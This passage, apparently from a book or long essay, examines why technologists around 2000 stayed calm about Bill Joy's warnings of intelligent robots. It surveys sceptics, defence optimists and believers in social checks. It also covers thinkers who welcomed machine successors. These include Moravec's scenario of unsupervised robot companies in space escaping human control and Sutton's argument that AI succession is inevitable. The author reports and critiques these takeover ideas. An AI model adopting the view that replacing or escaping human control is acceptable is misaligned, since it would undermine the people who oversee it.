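Joy had argued that computers a million times as powerful as those of the day would be enough for intelligent robots. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a pioneer of virtual reality, accepted that hardware would keep improving but denied that this would produce intelligence. He called the state of software the "Great Shame" of computer science.

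Lanier reasoned that before machines could design better machines, somebody had to write a program capable of starting the process, and that people had given no evidence that they could. Enthusiasts hoped that software would evolve by itself once computers were fast enough. But more than a decade of such research worldwide, some of it Lanier's own, had produced a few impressive results and nothing that made software better in general.

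Lanier blamed this partly on brittleness. A small mistake can stop a whole program, and large programs accumulate old code whose parts do not quite fit together. More data can also cancel out the gains from faster hardware. Ten years earlier, Lanier's laptop had taken about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was far faster but had to run overnight. One reason is that doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. For example, if the work grows with the square of the amount of data, as it commonly does, a computer that is 1,000 times faster and holds 1,000 times as much data will take 1,000 times as long.

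Lanier joked that if superintelligent robots were about to consume humanity, a Windows crash would save us and leave them begging for a reboot. He expected "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone had a job looking after computers. He also doubted that biologists would soon design plagues at a keyboard, because their databases and models were so incompatible that tired researchers had to move data between them.

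The joke is reassuring if the danger is an army of robots that has to function perfectly. It is less reassuring if the fear is that people will come to depend on machines they cannot control, because a crash is then part of the danger. Joy, like Lanier, saw that software was fragile, but he changed his mind about what that meant. His programs had never felt to him like the beginnings of a mind, but once he believed that the hardware was coming, their fragility frightened him. He had spent twenty years trying without success to make computers reliable, so he doubted that engineers would do any better with a "replacement species".

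Lanier's account also weakens the idea that technologists were calm because they thought dangerous machines were far off or impossible. As far as he could tell, "a large number" of his friends and colleagues expected computers to become the masters of matter and life within their lifetimes, perhaps around 2020. Most of his colleagues took it for granted that computers could be sentient, and he found his own disbelief unpopular and even resented. His impression may exaggerate how common these beliefs were among technologists, because he was complaining about being outnumbered and his circle included authors and entrepreneurs as well as programmers. But if he was even roughly right, many of the people around him expected such machines and carried on working, so any calm they felt needs another explanation.

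### Possible but distant

Brooks thought Searle and Lanier were both wrong, and suspected that neither could bear to give up the idea that human beings are special. In his view, people are machines made of biological molecules, so some machines already have emotions and consciousness. He saw no reason in principle why a machine made of silicon and steel could not have them too.

Brooks had seen other sceptics proved wrong about what machines could not do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that no computer would ever beat him at chess, and one did in 1967. By Brooks's account, Dreyfus then said that no program would beat a nationally ranked player, and later that none would beat the world champion, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997.

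Yet Brooks admitted that his own robots were not very lifelike. Visitors got bored with Kismet, a robot head with expressive features, and some began to treat it with disdain. Attempts to evolve artificial creatures in computers had started well and then stalled. He considered four possible reasons:

- Researchers had a few settings slightly wrong.
- They were testing their systems in worlds that were too simple.
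- They needed more computing power.
- They were missing some fundamental idea about how living things work.

If the problem was any of the first three, ordinary scientific work would eventually fix it. Brooks's example of a wrong setting was the number of layers in artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. He suggested that they might work better with five layers than with the usual three, but thought this was probably wrong because somebody should have discovered it already.

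Brooks took computing power more seriously. A chess program of the 1960s examined a few hundred positions a second. Deep Blue used much the same basic method but examined 200 million, and it seemed to Garry Kasparov, the champion it defeated, to be playing to a plan. Still, Brooks doubted that more power would be enough by itself.

Brooks's best guess was that the field lacked an idea, probably some new mathematics, which he called "the juice". He compared the situation to a simulation of falling and colliding objects whose programmer has left out mass. The falling looks right, because objects fall at the same rate whatever they weigh, but the collisions never will, however much the programmer tinkers. He thought the field needed "a few Einsteins or Edisons" to find whatever corresponded to mass.

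The need for an Einstein is a good reason to doubt a confident forecast of thinking machines by 2030, but a much weaker reason to expect them late, because nobody can say when an Einstein will appear. Brooks also imagined scientists from a society without computers who are given one to study. They would be baffled until they worked out the idea of computation, and then they would progress quickly. If AI was in a similar position, people might see little progress for decades and then have little time to prepare.

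Brooks expected practical household robots that could dust and do laundry within twenty years or less, according to Beliefnet's *Robots R Us* (2002), but he was vaguer about machines with feelings. A review in the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported his view that the moral questions such machines raise might be a long way off. He also wrote in *People are Morphing into Machines* (2000) that robots would never take over from people, because people would have merged with machines by then and would stay a step ahead. Someone who believed this would have little reason to panic even if the machines came early.

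### Doubts about Joy's reasoning

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied to Joy that society would shape the new technologies, while Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, challenged Joy's argument about robots. Bringsjord (2006) took Joy as the leading example of a pessimist who thinks that AI will inevitably produce powerful robots that behave immorally. He made no prediction of his own about machines. He granted that the future might be dark, but argued that Joy's reasoning did not show that it would be, and that we should fear what people might do with robots more than the robots themselves. He proposed that engineers express an ethical code in formal logic and make robots obey it, so that people could check in advance what the robots would be allowed to do.

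Joy's argument did have gaps. He inferred an intelligent robot from the computing power he expected in 2030, then called it "only a small step" from there to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. Lanier's objections all apply to the first inference, and Joy said little to defend the second. Bringsjord also noticed that Joy's sources assumed a person is a kind of software that can be moved from one body to another. Kurzweil's promise of immortality depends heavily on that assumption, but a machine takeover hardly depends on it, because a takeover could happen whatever people are made of.

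A bad argument for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false, so a reader who rejects Joy's essay just goes back to what he believed before reading it. Bringsjord had separate reasons for thinking that human minds are not computer programs. One was that if they were, the best scientists in the world would have built one after enough years of trying. They had been trying since about 1950, and after fifty years, which he thought was enough, no machine could hold a conversation as well as a sharp toddler. He added that his case against Joy did not depend on this argument. Its weakness is the assumption that fifty years is enough, since the same reasoning could have been used in 1900 to conclude that heavier-than-air flight was impossible.

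Others found the conclusion implausible. At Stanford, Kevin Kelly said that new species seldom replace old ones, because it is easier to find a new niche than to take an occupied one. This makes Moravec's South American marsupials look like an exception, but humans have displaced many other species. Sid Karin, who directed an American supercomputing partnership, welcomed the debate that Joy had started but did not believe that technologists were "inevitably creating monsters". Karin gave no technical reason, and monsters could be quite likely without being inevitable.

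### Does "not soon" mean "no need to worry"?

An engineer in 2000 who was right that dangerous machines were far off could relax only if she would have enough warning to prepare for them. If precautions would take five years and everybody would see the machines coming twenty years ahead, she would lose nothing by waiting. She might even gain, since safeguards designed for the wrong kind of machine would be wasted. Bringsjord's logical code, for example, would suit a robot that reasons by explicit rules, but it is hard to apply to one whose behaviour comes from millions of learned connections.

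Waiting is riskier when precautions are slow and the danger's arrival date is uncertain. In an example with invented numbers, an engineer's best guess is that dangerous machines will arrive in 2050, but she gives them a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2020, 15 percent by 2030, 30 percent by 2040 and 50 percent by 2050. Precautions take twenty years.

| Work on precautions starts | Precautions are ready | Chance, judged in 2000, that the machines come first |
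|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2020 | 5% |
| 2010 | 2030 | 15% |
| 2020 | 2040 | 30% |
| 2030 | 2050 | 50% |

A ten-year delay triples the risk, from 5 to 15 percent, even though her best guess is that the machines are half a century away. That date alone doesn't justify waiting, though she might still decide to wait if she thinks early work would be useless or the danger is small even without precautions.

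The precautions Joy wanted would have been slow to put in place, since he was asking for worldwide inspection of commercial laboratories. His own essay includes a discouraging precedent, the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. Although everyone could see the danger by then, countries did not agree on controls before the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the plan was never adopted.

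A technologist in 2000 could reasonably have thought that a problem thirty years away needed only a few dozen specialists and that she need not be one of them. But if everyone reasons this way and nobody checks whether the specialists exist, the work does not get done. The acquaintances who told Joy that the universities were full of bioethicists may have made this mistake.

Moravec expected it to take thirty or forty years to build robots that could reason, which is close to the 2030 date that frightened Joy, so the predicted dates explain less of their difference in alarm than one might expect.

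Some people may have believed in intelligent machines without fearing them because they imagined machines only as clever as a person, which would seem more like colleagues than threats. The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in *Superintelligence* (2014) that most of AI's pioneers imagined machines reaching the human level but did not go on to imagine what would follow. Turing and Good were among the exceptions, and the computer scientists who answered Michie's poll in 1972 had at least been asked about a takeover.

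In discussing the ethics of intelligent robots, Brooks worried mainly about how people should treat them. He thought it might be wrong to use robots with feelings as slaves, and that we might become responsible for their welfare, as we are for children. In the same chapter he imagined aliens with mental powers that humans lack, and asked whether they would think us able to build artificial creatures like ourselves. He did not ask there what would happen if a creature we had built acquired those powers.

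### How the premises of 2000 have fared

In 2000 a sceptic could truthfully say that computers learned little, had no common sense and could not hold a real conversation. Brooks added that no vision system was very good at separating objects from their background, reading facial expressions or recognising objects in general.

All of this had changed by 2026. Neural networks with many layers, trained on huge collections of pictures and text, can recognise faces and objects well, even on an ordinary phone. Much of the improvement came from deeper networks and more computing power, two of the routes that Brooks had doubted. He was partly right, because researchers also needed new ideas about how to arrange and train the networks, but they did not need the new mathematics of life that he had expected.

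Conversation is the clearest case. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text with a human and a program at once for five minutes, then say which was which. The language model GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular sort of person, passed for the human 73 percent of the time. Lanier had predicted in 2000 that a program would win such a contest within years, but he objected that it could win either because it had become cleverer or because people had become stupider to accommodate it. He was partly right, since ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s that turns people's remarks into questions, passed for human 23 percent of the time in the same study. Gullible judges can explain ELIZA's score, but not the 50-point gap between ELIZA and GPT-4.5. The sharp toddler in Bringsjord's comparison is no longer ahead of machines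 either.

Lanier's claim about brittleness was true of software that people write line by line, and he was still making it six years later in Cato Unbound's *The Gory Antigora* (2006). It does not fit software that learns, such as a chatbot, which will usually answer a misspelt question even though a misspelt command will stop an ordinary program. By 2026 such systems were also writing a good deal of working software, although nobody had worked out how to write an intelligent program by hand. Lanier had allowed for something like this when he said that faster hardware would not be enough "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

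Common sense is harder to judge. Chatbots can explain why nobody should dry a cat in a microwave, but they also make mistakes that no child would make. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that common sense depends on an internal model of how the world works, which existing systems largely lacked. He still disputes that language models alone will reach human intelligence.

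Pessimistic forecasts about robots doing physical work have held up better. In *Robots, After All* (2003), Moravec wrote that computers would soon handle most of our information but would still not take out the garbage or assemble kit furniture. Brooks's twenty-year forecast for household robots ended in 2022, when many homes had a robot vacuum cleaner but hardly any had a robot that could do the laundry. Machines learned to write software before they could fold a shirt. This is almost the reverse of the order Moravec described at Stanford, in which robots would progress from vacuuming to harder tasks and learn to reason last.

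No experiment of this kind can refute Searle, because he accepted from the start that machines could produce the behaviour. He reviewed Bostrom's book for The New York Review of Books in 2014, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth made a related argument that consciousness probably depends on being alive.

The sceptics described the machines of 2000 accurately, and it was reasonable to expect slow progress from a field that had disappointed people for decades. They were also right about the near future, since 2020 passed without the cataclysm that Lanier's colleagues expected. They were less reasonable when they treated past failures as a permanent limit, as Bringsjord did with his fifty years and Dreyfus with his chess players. Hardly anyone foresaw how quickly learning systems would improve. Even some of the people who built them, including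 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, later shortened their own timescales.

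## Optimism about benefits, defences and machine successors

Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were calm even though they expected machines to overtake people within a few decades. Both are usually called optimists, but the optimists of 2000 held quite different beliefs. Some expected defences to keep pace with new weapons and accidents. Some trusted society's laws, protests and markets to steer a dangerous technology away from disaster. Others expected machines to replace human beings and welcomed this. Moravec believed in defences and also looked forward to the replacement, which makes the two views easy to confuse.

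The same bad news would not undermine all of these beliefs. A plague that no vaccine could stop would weaken trust in defences, but it would matter much less to someone who thought robots should replace humans.

### Defences that keep pace

Kurzweil told *Wired*'s readers that giving up broad fields of research would drive the work underground and weaken defences against its misuse. The knowledge needed to design a dangerous virus overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to design a vaccine against it. If responsible laboratories stop work and a terrorist carries on, the people defending against him won't understand what he has made. Kurzweil also objected that stopping would mean giving up research that might cure diseases that kill millions of people.

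In essays he wrote after Joy's, Kurzweil used computer viruses as a test case. They copy themselves, anyone with some skill can write one, and no government had to license the people who fought them. Yet programmers had kept the damage small compared with the benefits of computers. Kurzweil thought the obvious objection, that computer viruses do not kill anybody, helped his case, because more people are willing to release a nonlethal virus than a deadly one, and the world would respond to a deadly one with much more effort.

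He was probably right about most people who write viruses. But Joy worried about the rare person who wants to kill as many people as possible, and the prospect of deaths would not deter that person. The owner of an infected computer can also wipe it and restore its files from a backup, which nobody can do for a biosphere.

At Hofstadter's Stanford symposium, Moravec compared society to a body. He said the first organisms that reproduced acquired immune systems only after other organisms had begun to eat them. Society had responded to dangerous inventions in much the same way. Anyone could learn to make a fertiliser bomb, and Kaczynski had shown what one person could do with explosives, but such attacks remained isolated because people had found ways to counter them. Moravec expected an engineered disease to appear sooner or later, most likely from a well-funded military laboratory, and thought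 it might do considerable damage. The world would then mobilise a thousand times as many people to fight the disease as had created it.

A thousand times as many researchers will help only if they can find an answer sooner. In an invented example, a disease starts with 100 infected people and the total doubles every three days. If researchers need 60 days to produce and distribute a treatment, about 100 million people will have been infected by then. If the extra researchers cut the time to 30 days, the total will be about 100,000. But some steps, such as waiting to see whether a treatment harms patients, take about as long however many researchers there are.

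The comparison with immune systems also offers limited reassurance. Immune systems evolved because many creatures without good ones died while others survived to reproduce. This process works for a large population whose members can die separately. There is only one humanity, so a defence developed after the first complete failure would come too late.

Moravec thought the chance of stopping the new technologies was "essentially zero", because people could develop them on a small scale and any company that made a process slightly better would grow at its competitors' expense. Somebody who believes this may see little point in raising the alarm, even if he thinks the danger is serious. Moravec also suggested that people could escape diseases altogether by ceasing to be biological, though this defence would not protect anyone who wanted to keep a biological body.

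Joy's main objection was that the shields might be as dangerous as the threats. He cited the worry that Drexler's nanotechnological shield might attack the biosphere, and also the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had thought a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but he expected the technology to also produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles. Joy thought shields against robots and engineered organisms would have similar side effects and could not be ready in time.

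Joy's argument that defences would be as dangerous as the threats is convincing for some defences but not others. A shield that can hunt down and destroy self-copying machines anywhere on Earth has to be about as capable as they are, and somebody has to control it. A machine strong enough to restrain superior robots raises the same problem. But vaccines and networks of clinics that report unusual illnesses are not as dangerous as a plague. Joy didn't discuss such defences separately, so he gave Kurzweil too little credit on biology.

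Some technologists became less worried when they looked into the engineering. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel (2000) recalled that *Engines of Creation*, the book that had given Joy "a sense of calm", left him seriously depressed for many months because he thought grey goo would destroy civilisation. He felt better when he and other enthusiasts in Silicon Valley learned how hard grey goo would be to design. The mathematician John von Neumann had described a self-copying machine half a century earlier, and nobody had yet built one, let alone one that could survive in the wild. Toth-Fejel also thought that anyone able to build such a machine could fairly easily give it stored instructions that could not mutate.

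That last safeguard would stop a careful engineer's machines from evolving into something worse, but a malicious engineer could leave it out. Toth-Fejel's forecast was optimistic only compared with extinction: humanity would most likely "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes".

### Trusting society to apply the brakes

Within weeks of Joy's essay, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that Joy could see a technological juggernaut clearly but could not see its controls. They expanded the argument in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and director of its research centre in Palo Alto, where both Ralph Merkle and Eric Drexler had worked on nanotechnology. Duguid was a researcher at Berkeley and a consultant to the centre.

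They complained that technologists have tunnel vision, looking at what a technology could do and forgetting the people who will regulate it, buy it, protest against it or find it too annoying to use. Nuclear power was the main example. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, predicted that uranium would heat and light homes and that a power plant the size of a typewriter would drive cars. He thought the remaining difficulties were matters of detail. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but in 2001 there were around 100.

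Some of the obstacles to nuclear power were technical, but many were social. Regulators imposed rules, environmentalists campaigned, coal and gas producers defended their interests, and people living near nuclear plants objected. Both the enthusiasts who expected a nuclear paradise and the pessimists who expected an apocalypse had overlooked these obstacles. Brown and Duguid thought Joy had made the same mistake about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. They pointed to the public resistance that had recently upset the plans of companies selling genetically modified crops.

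Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though the first few steps made all the others easy. Joy had gone from computer simulations to runaway nanotechnology, and from one intelligent robot to a robot species. They thought these were enormous steps, and that people would have many opportunities to interfere along the way.

In Joy's argument, self-replication seemed to leave the least time for people to intervene. Brown and Duguid replied that nothing replicates on its own. A seaweed that had escaped from aquariums was spreading over the sea floor off France and California, but only because it had found a suitable place with no predators. Merkle had said that artificial replicators worked in carefully controlled artificial environments. Early ones would therefore be weak, and people could control them through what they depended on, much as cities had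 curbed infections with burial rules, sanitary codes and a campaign against spitting. Unlike the native seaweeds, people can also organise against a threat.

Brown and Duguid also doubted claims about intelligent robots. They thought that people learn judgement and common sense by living with one another, so robots would not threaten society until they could do things like join a union or take part in a committee meeting. Experts at the Humanoids 2000 conference at MIT had collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five.

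People in the field gave this striking answer in the same year that Joy's essay appeared. Brown and Duguid don't say how many experts answered or whether the zero was an average that hid a few dissenters. Still, the answer reflects disbelief in the danger and has little to do with trust in society, since an expert who is certain that robots will never displace anybody has no reason to rely on regulators to prevent it.

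Brown and Duguid thought the threats were real, and that society would have to put as much energy into inventing new institutions as into new machines. They were encouraged by the early twentieth century, when Americans responded to rapid industrial change with antitrust laws, the Red Cross and many other organisations. But they thought exaggerated fear could itself be harmful. The economist Thomas Malthus had calculated that by 2000 there would be 256 times as many people as in his day and only nine times as much food. The population actually grew about sixfold, and his argument had by then helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor.

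Brown and Duguid called Malthus, H. G. Wells and Joy self-unfulfilling prophets, people whose warnings lead society to act and so prevent the disasters they predict. They hoped Joy would be wrong for this reason, and thanked him for speaking up when so many other enthusiasts were complacently saying there was no danger ahead.

Malthus is a poor example of a warning that helped prevent a disaster. By Brown and Duguid's own account in the longer version, he was wrong because farms became far more productive and families in cities had fewer children, and neither change depended on his warning. The year 2000 computer bug, which they also mention, is a better example. Programmers knew that many computers might misread the date, organisations spent years fixing them, and little went wrong, but in that case everybody knew the cause and the deadline.

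The nuclear comparison is also incomplete. Society slowed the nuclear car and the household reactor. Protest and regulation also slowed the construction of reactors, but partly because of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and Joy was worried about technologies whose first bad accident might leave no chance to respond. Weapons were much harder to stop. Joy recalled that the physicists at Los Alamos kept working on the atomic bomb after the surrender of Germany, which they had feared would build one first. By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

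Even if Brown and Duguid were right about everything else, their argument cannot justify general calm, because it depends on somebody being alarmed. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 20 percent if nobody acts and 2 percent if enough people campaign, regulate and research safety. An engineer who expects others to do these things can truthfully say the risk is 2 percent. But if every engineer uses this figure as a reason not to get involved, the risk is 20 percent.

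People had marched against nuclear power because they had heard of Hiroshima, but few people in 2000 knew anything about nanotechnology. Campaigners were therefore unlikely to stop it without a warning from people who understood it, most of whom were technologists.

### Welcoming the machines

Moravec set out his hopes in *Mind Children* (1988), named after his term for the intelligent machines of the future. He thought of them as humanity's offspring, since people would build and teach them. In the abstract of his talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he wrote that the outcome could be described, depending on a person's point of view, as humanity producing "a worthy successor" or as humanity overcoming its inherited limits and turning itself into something new.

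The talk first described a period in which people stayed in charge. Robots would do all the important work, and governments would tax the robot companies to pay everybody a pension. The retirement age would gradually fall until people retired at birth. Voters would keep the companies obedient by building laws into the software that set the companies' goals. A company made this way would have no desire to cheat and would be happy to die to stay within the law. Other companies would be programmed to withhold services from any company that still went wrong, or to suppress it by force.

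In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile, Charles Platt pointed out to Moravec that the police rules were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the whole system seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said that everything would depend on how people created it, and that writing the laws for these machines would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

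Moravec didn't expect human control to last. He thought robot companies would move some of their work into space, where they would find plentiful energy and minerals and no regulation. Sooner or later a company would go bankrupt and leave its research division there unsupervised. The abandoned machines, which he called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", would compete, evolve and use up the materials around them.

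Moravec said that robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. The remark comes from an interview with Platt, part of which is preserved on Elon University's *Superhumanism* page. Platt found him irrepressibly good-humoured, even when he was talking about human extinction. But Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, said that Moravec's *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose called some of its ideas "horrific".

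Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, took much the same view. In his *Scientific American* essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he answered the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children." He didn't think it made much sense to speak of "us" and "them".

Most of Minsky's essay is about the defects of human beings. People wear out, he wrote, and medicine had done nothing to raise the maximum human lifespan above about 115 years. They also learn very slowly, as memory experiments suggested that they could retain only about two bits of information a second. At that rate, someone learning for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would collect about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. Minsky wanted to use nanotechnology to replace the body and eventually every part of the brain. The new minds might think a million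 times faster than ours, so that half a minute would seem to them as long as a year.

He did see some danger. He calculated that a machine able to copy itself in a week could have a billion copies in less than a year, and wrote that we must always take care with things that can reproduce, including ourselves. He also asked how many machine successors, or "mind-children", we should make and who should decide what they were like. He did not discuss what would happen if they had no use for humans.

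Before writing the essay, Minsky tried his ideas out on several audiences. At least three quarters of the people seemed to think that human lives were already long enough. They asked whether living for 500 years would be boring and what they would do if they outlived all their friends. His scientist friends had few such worries and said they could use many centuries to solve the problems that interested them. These polls were informal, and Minsky's friends were not typical scientists. But if some technologists wanted a much longer life more than other people did, they had a reason to accept risks that others would refuse.

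In an example with invented numbers, a fifty-year-old engineer expects to live another 35 years if research stops. She believes that if it continues, she has a 60 percent chance of living another 1,000 years as a machine and a 40 percent chance of dying in a catastrophe in 20 years. That averages 608 more years, so if she cares only about the length of her own life, she should want the research to continue despite a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

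Kurzweil, who hoped for near-immortality, was in something like this position. He said that humanity had a better than even chance of coming through, which is consistent with a 40 percent chance of disaster. Danny Hillis expected people to get used to such changes. He said that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200.

The engineer's figure of 608 years fails to account for people who never accepted the bet but would die in a catastrophe, including those in Minsky's audiences who thought that 80 years was plenty. It also leaves out the later generations who would never be born.

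The merger Kurzweil wanted differs from the replacement Moravec described, because people who merge with machines are supposed to survive as part of them. Toth-Fejel thought both Kaczynski and Moravec had overlooked this possibility. He argued that if engineers understood intelligence well enough to give it to machines, they could use the same knowledge to make themselves more intelligent. But knowing how to build a fast machine from scratch might not help much in speeding up a brain.

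Moravec and Minsky accepted the forecast that horrified Joy, but they saw the machines as worthy heirs to humanity, as did Cora, the imaginary engineer. So they would have welcomed news that the machines were coming sooner than expected.

Minsky and Moravec probably meant what they said about robot children, although Minsky had a taste for outrageous remarks. John Horgan recalled in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to take advantage of this, and advised him not to use such a remark unless Minsky had repeated it three times. But Minsky published his views about robot children in a magazine article and later revised it, and Moravec repeated his in books, talks and interviews for over a decade.

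### Are they really our children?

Joy rejected the comparison with children, arguing that a robot's existence would not resemble a human one in any sense we understand and that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He thought that people who copied themselves into machines might lose their humanity. He also drew on the French writer Jacques Attali, who had described how people dreamed in turn of eternity, liberty and equality, and had proposed a fourth ideal, fraternity, in which people find happiness in the happiness of others. Joy concluded that living for ever was only one possible utopia, and perhaps not the best.

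The comparison also fails in a more practical way. Children usually outlive their parents without causing their deaths, whereas Moravec's robot industries would make the necessities of life too expensive for humans to survive. Few people would be comforted that a family line was continuing if a son had bought every house and farm in the country and left his father to starve.

Moravec could answer that a good pension system would prevent this, at least for a long while. He could also say that what matters about humanity is its knowledge and curiosity, which the robots would carry further. In that case the disagreement is about values, and no experiment can settle it. But whether the robots would have minds is a factual question, and it matters because even Moravec might not welcome successors as mindless as Searle's argument implies. Minsky had "no patience" with arguments like Searle's, which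 he thought assumed what they set out to prove.

Two scholars have traced these hopes to religion. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western technology had long been linked to the Christian hope of recovering the perfection Adam lost. He saw the dream of freeing the mind from the body, common among artificial intelligence enthusiasts, as a late example of this hope. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared Moravec's and Kurzweil's books with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people feel trapped in a bad world and weak bodies, and expect a new world where they will have better bodies.

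Geraci's comparison to religious belief clearly fits Minsky's complaints about the human body. It also suggests a reason for the enthusiasts' calm, since a believer who expects to be saved can look forward to the end of the world. But a hope isn't false because it resembles a religious one, and Joy also used religious language, describing the dream of robots doing all our work as a return to Eden and nanotechnology as a Faustian bargain. The comparison would fit many of the critics almost as well as the enthusiasts, because ancient writers about the end of the world also described great destruction.

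A technologist could also be hopeful without a substitute for religion. Toth-Fejel wrote openly about God, and thought Joy had gone wrong by accepting Kaczynski's assumption that people are worth only what they can do. He believed that human beings have value because they exist, so machines that did everything better would not make them superfluous. This is a good answer to despair about losing one's job to a robot, but it gives no protection against robots that don't treat people as valuable.

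Machine succession still has defenders. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession was inevitable. He reasoned that nobody can stop the research because nobody controls humanity as a whole. Eventually, he argued, researchers will understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He allowed that the result could be good or bad, and suggested that people could choose to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

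Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen. Whether to welcome it is a separate question, as Sutton recognised by calling it a choice. The American writer Daniel Faggella is more particular about what he would welcome, and uses Moravec's old phrase "worthy successor" for a machine so capable and morally valuable that people should be glad to let it determine the future. Someone who holds this view has good reason to be alarmed about unworthy machines taking over, and Faggella has argued for international control of the race to build them.

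### Does optimism make people calm?

Optimism doesn't explain why an engineer is calm if our only evidence of her optimism is that she expects things to go well. To test whether optimism makes her calmer, researchers need to measure her hopes separately from her judgement of the danger, or change one and see what happens to the other.

Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for judging both the risk and the benefit of something from one overall feeling. Someone who dislikes nuclear power will call it very dangerous and not much use, even without knowing the accident statistics, while someone who likes it will call it safe and useful. In surveys, people who see large benefits will therefore tend to see small risks. In reality, though, risks and benefits often go together, because people rarely put up with a dangerous technology that is useless.

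In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and two colleagues reported two tests of this idea. In one, students judged the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies, some of them under time pressure. The hurried students were more inclined to call the useful things safe and the useless things dangerous, as we would expect if people fall back on their feelings when they have no time to think.

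In the other test, students read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text described either the benefits or the risks as high or low, and gave no information about the other. On the whole, students who read that the benefits were high came to think the risks were lower, and those who read that the risks were high came to think less of the benefits. This is better evidence than a survey because the researchers decided who read what, so the information about benefits must have caused the change in perceived risk.

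Experts do something similar. Slovic's reviews of this research describe a study in which members of the British Toxicological Society rated chemicals such as benzene and aspirin from bad to good, then quickly judged the risk from a tiny exposure, less than a hundredth of the amount that would begin to concern a regulator. They tended to give higher risks to the chemicals they disliked, though toxicologists are trained to think about doses and might have been expected to rate nearly all the chemicals as about equally harmless at that exposure.

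Joy's experience with *Engines of Creation* fits the affect heuristic well, since he liked the vision and forgot the dangers. But Toth-Fejel read the same book and was miserable for months. The heuristic can explain how people's feelings about a technology's benefits carry over to its risks, but not why two technologists with similar interests first reacted to the book in opposite ways.

In 1980 Neil Weinstein reported a different kind of optimism. College students asked to compare their own chances with their classmates' tended to think they were more likely than average to enjoy good events, such as getting a good job, and less likely to suffer bad ones, such as a serious illness. These judgments could not be right for nearly all of the students. The bias was stronger for bad events they thought they could control.

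This finding is harder to apply to human extinction. A student can think he is less likely than his classmates to have a heart attack, but machines that killed everybody would kill them all. The finding might apply to laboratories instead. An engineer could believe that a terrible accident is quite likely somewhere in the industry but very unlikely in her own laboratory, where she knows the people and has some control over the work. If the engineers in every laboratory believe this, none of them will see a reason to stop work.

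None of these experiments shows that AI researchers in 2000 were calm because they liked computers. The participants were students and toxicologists, and their feelings showed most clearly in hasty judgements. A roboticist who has thought about machine takeover for ten years may rely much less on feelings, or may have spent that time finding arguments to support them. The toxicologists' ratings were suspect because they could be compared with a reasonable answer, whereas nobody knew the true risk from intelligent machines. Judgements of risk could also affect feelings, since a researcher who has concluded on good evidence that her work is safe will probably feel happier about it.

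A direct test would be to have half of a group of AI researchers read about diseases that AI might cure, with no mention of danger, while the other half read something unrelated. If the first half then estimated a lower chance of catastrophe than the second, their hopes would have influenced their judgement of the risk.

Even a clear result would not apply to the best-known optimists. People who rely on the affect heuristic should see small risks where they see large benefits, but Kurzweil saw enormous benefits and put the chance of survival at only better than even. Moravec agreed that his safeguards were unstable and expected people to lose control in the end. Correcting a bias in his estimate of the risk would not have alarmed him, because he had already accepted that machines would replace us and welcomed it.

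## Habituation to steady technical change

When Joy asked why he and others had not been more worried, his first answer was "our bias toward instant familiarity and unquestioning acceptance". News of technical advances arrived almost every day, and he thought this made it easy to get jaded and miss a new kind of threat.

Danny Hillis also expected people to get used to technical change, but this didn't bother him. He had cofounded a supercomputer company and a foundation that was building a clock to run for 10,000 years, as a protest against society's short attention span. Joy, who respected his scientific knowledge more than anyone else's, flew to Los Angeles to show him the passages from Kurzweil and Moravec over dinner. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, but he was talking about merging with robots, not about a machine takeover.

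Joy claimed that people had stopped noticing a danger, which would be a mistake, while Hillis predicted that people would adapt, which may be reasonable. The birth of the first baby conceived outside the body horrified many people in 1978, but few are horrified by such births now, largely because the children turned out to be healthy.

Hillis took comfort from the gradualness of change, but the same gradualness makes the surrender of decisions in the Kaczynski passage frightening. People also have to survive a change to adapt to it, and they can correct a mistake only while it is still reversible.

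### Dulled by repetition

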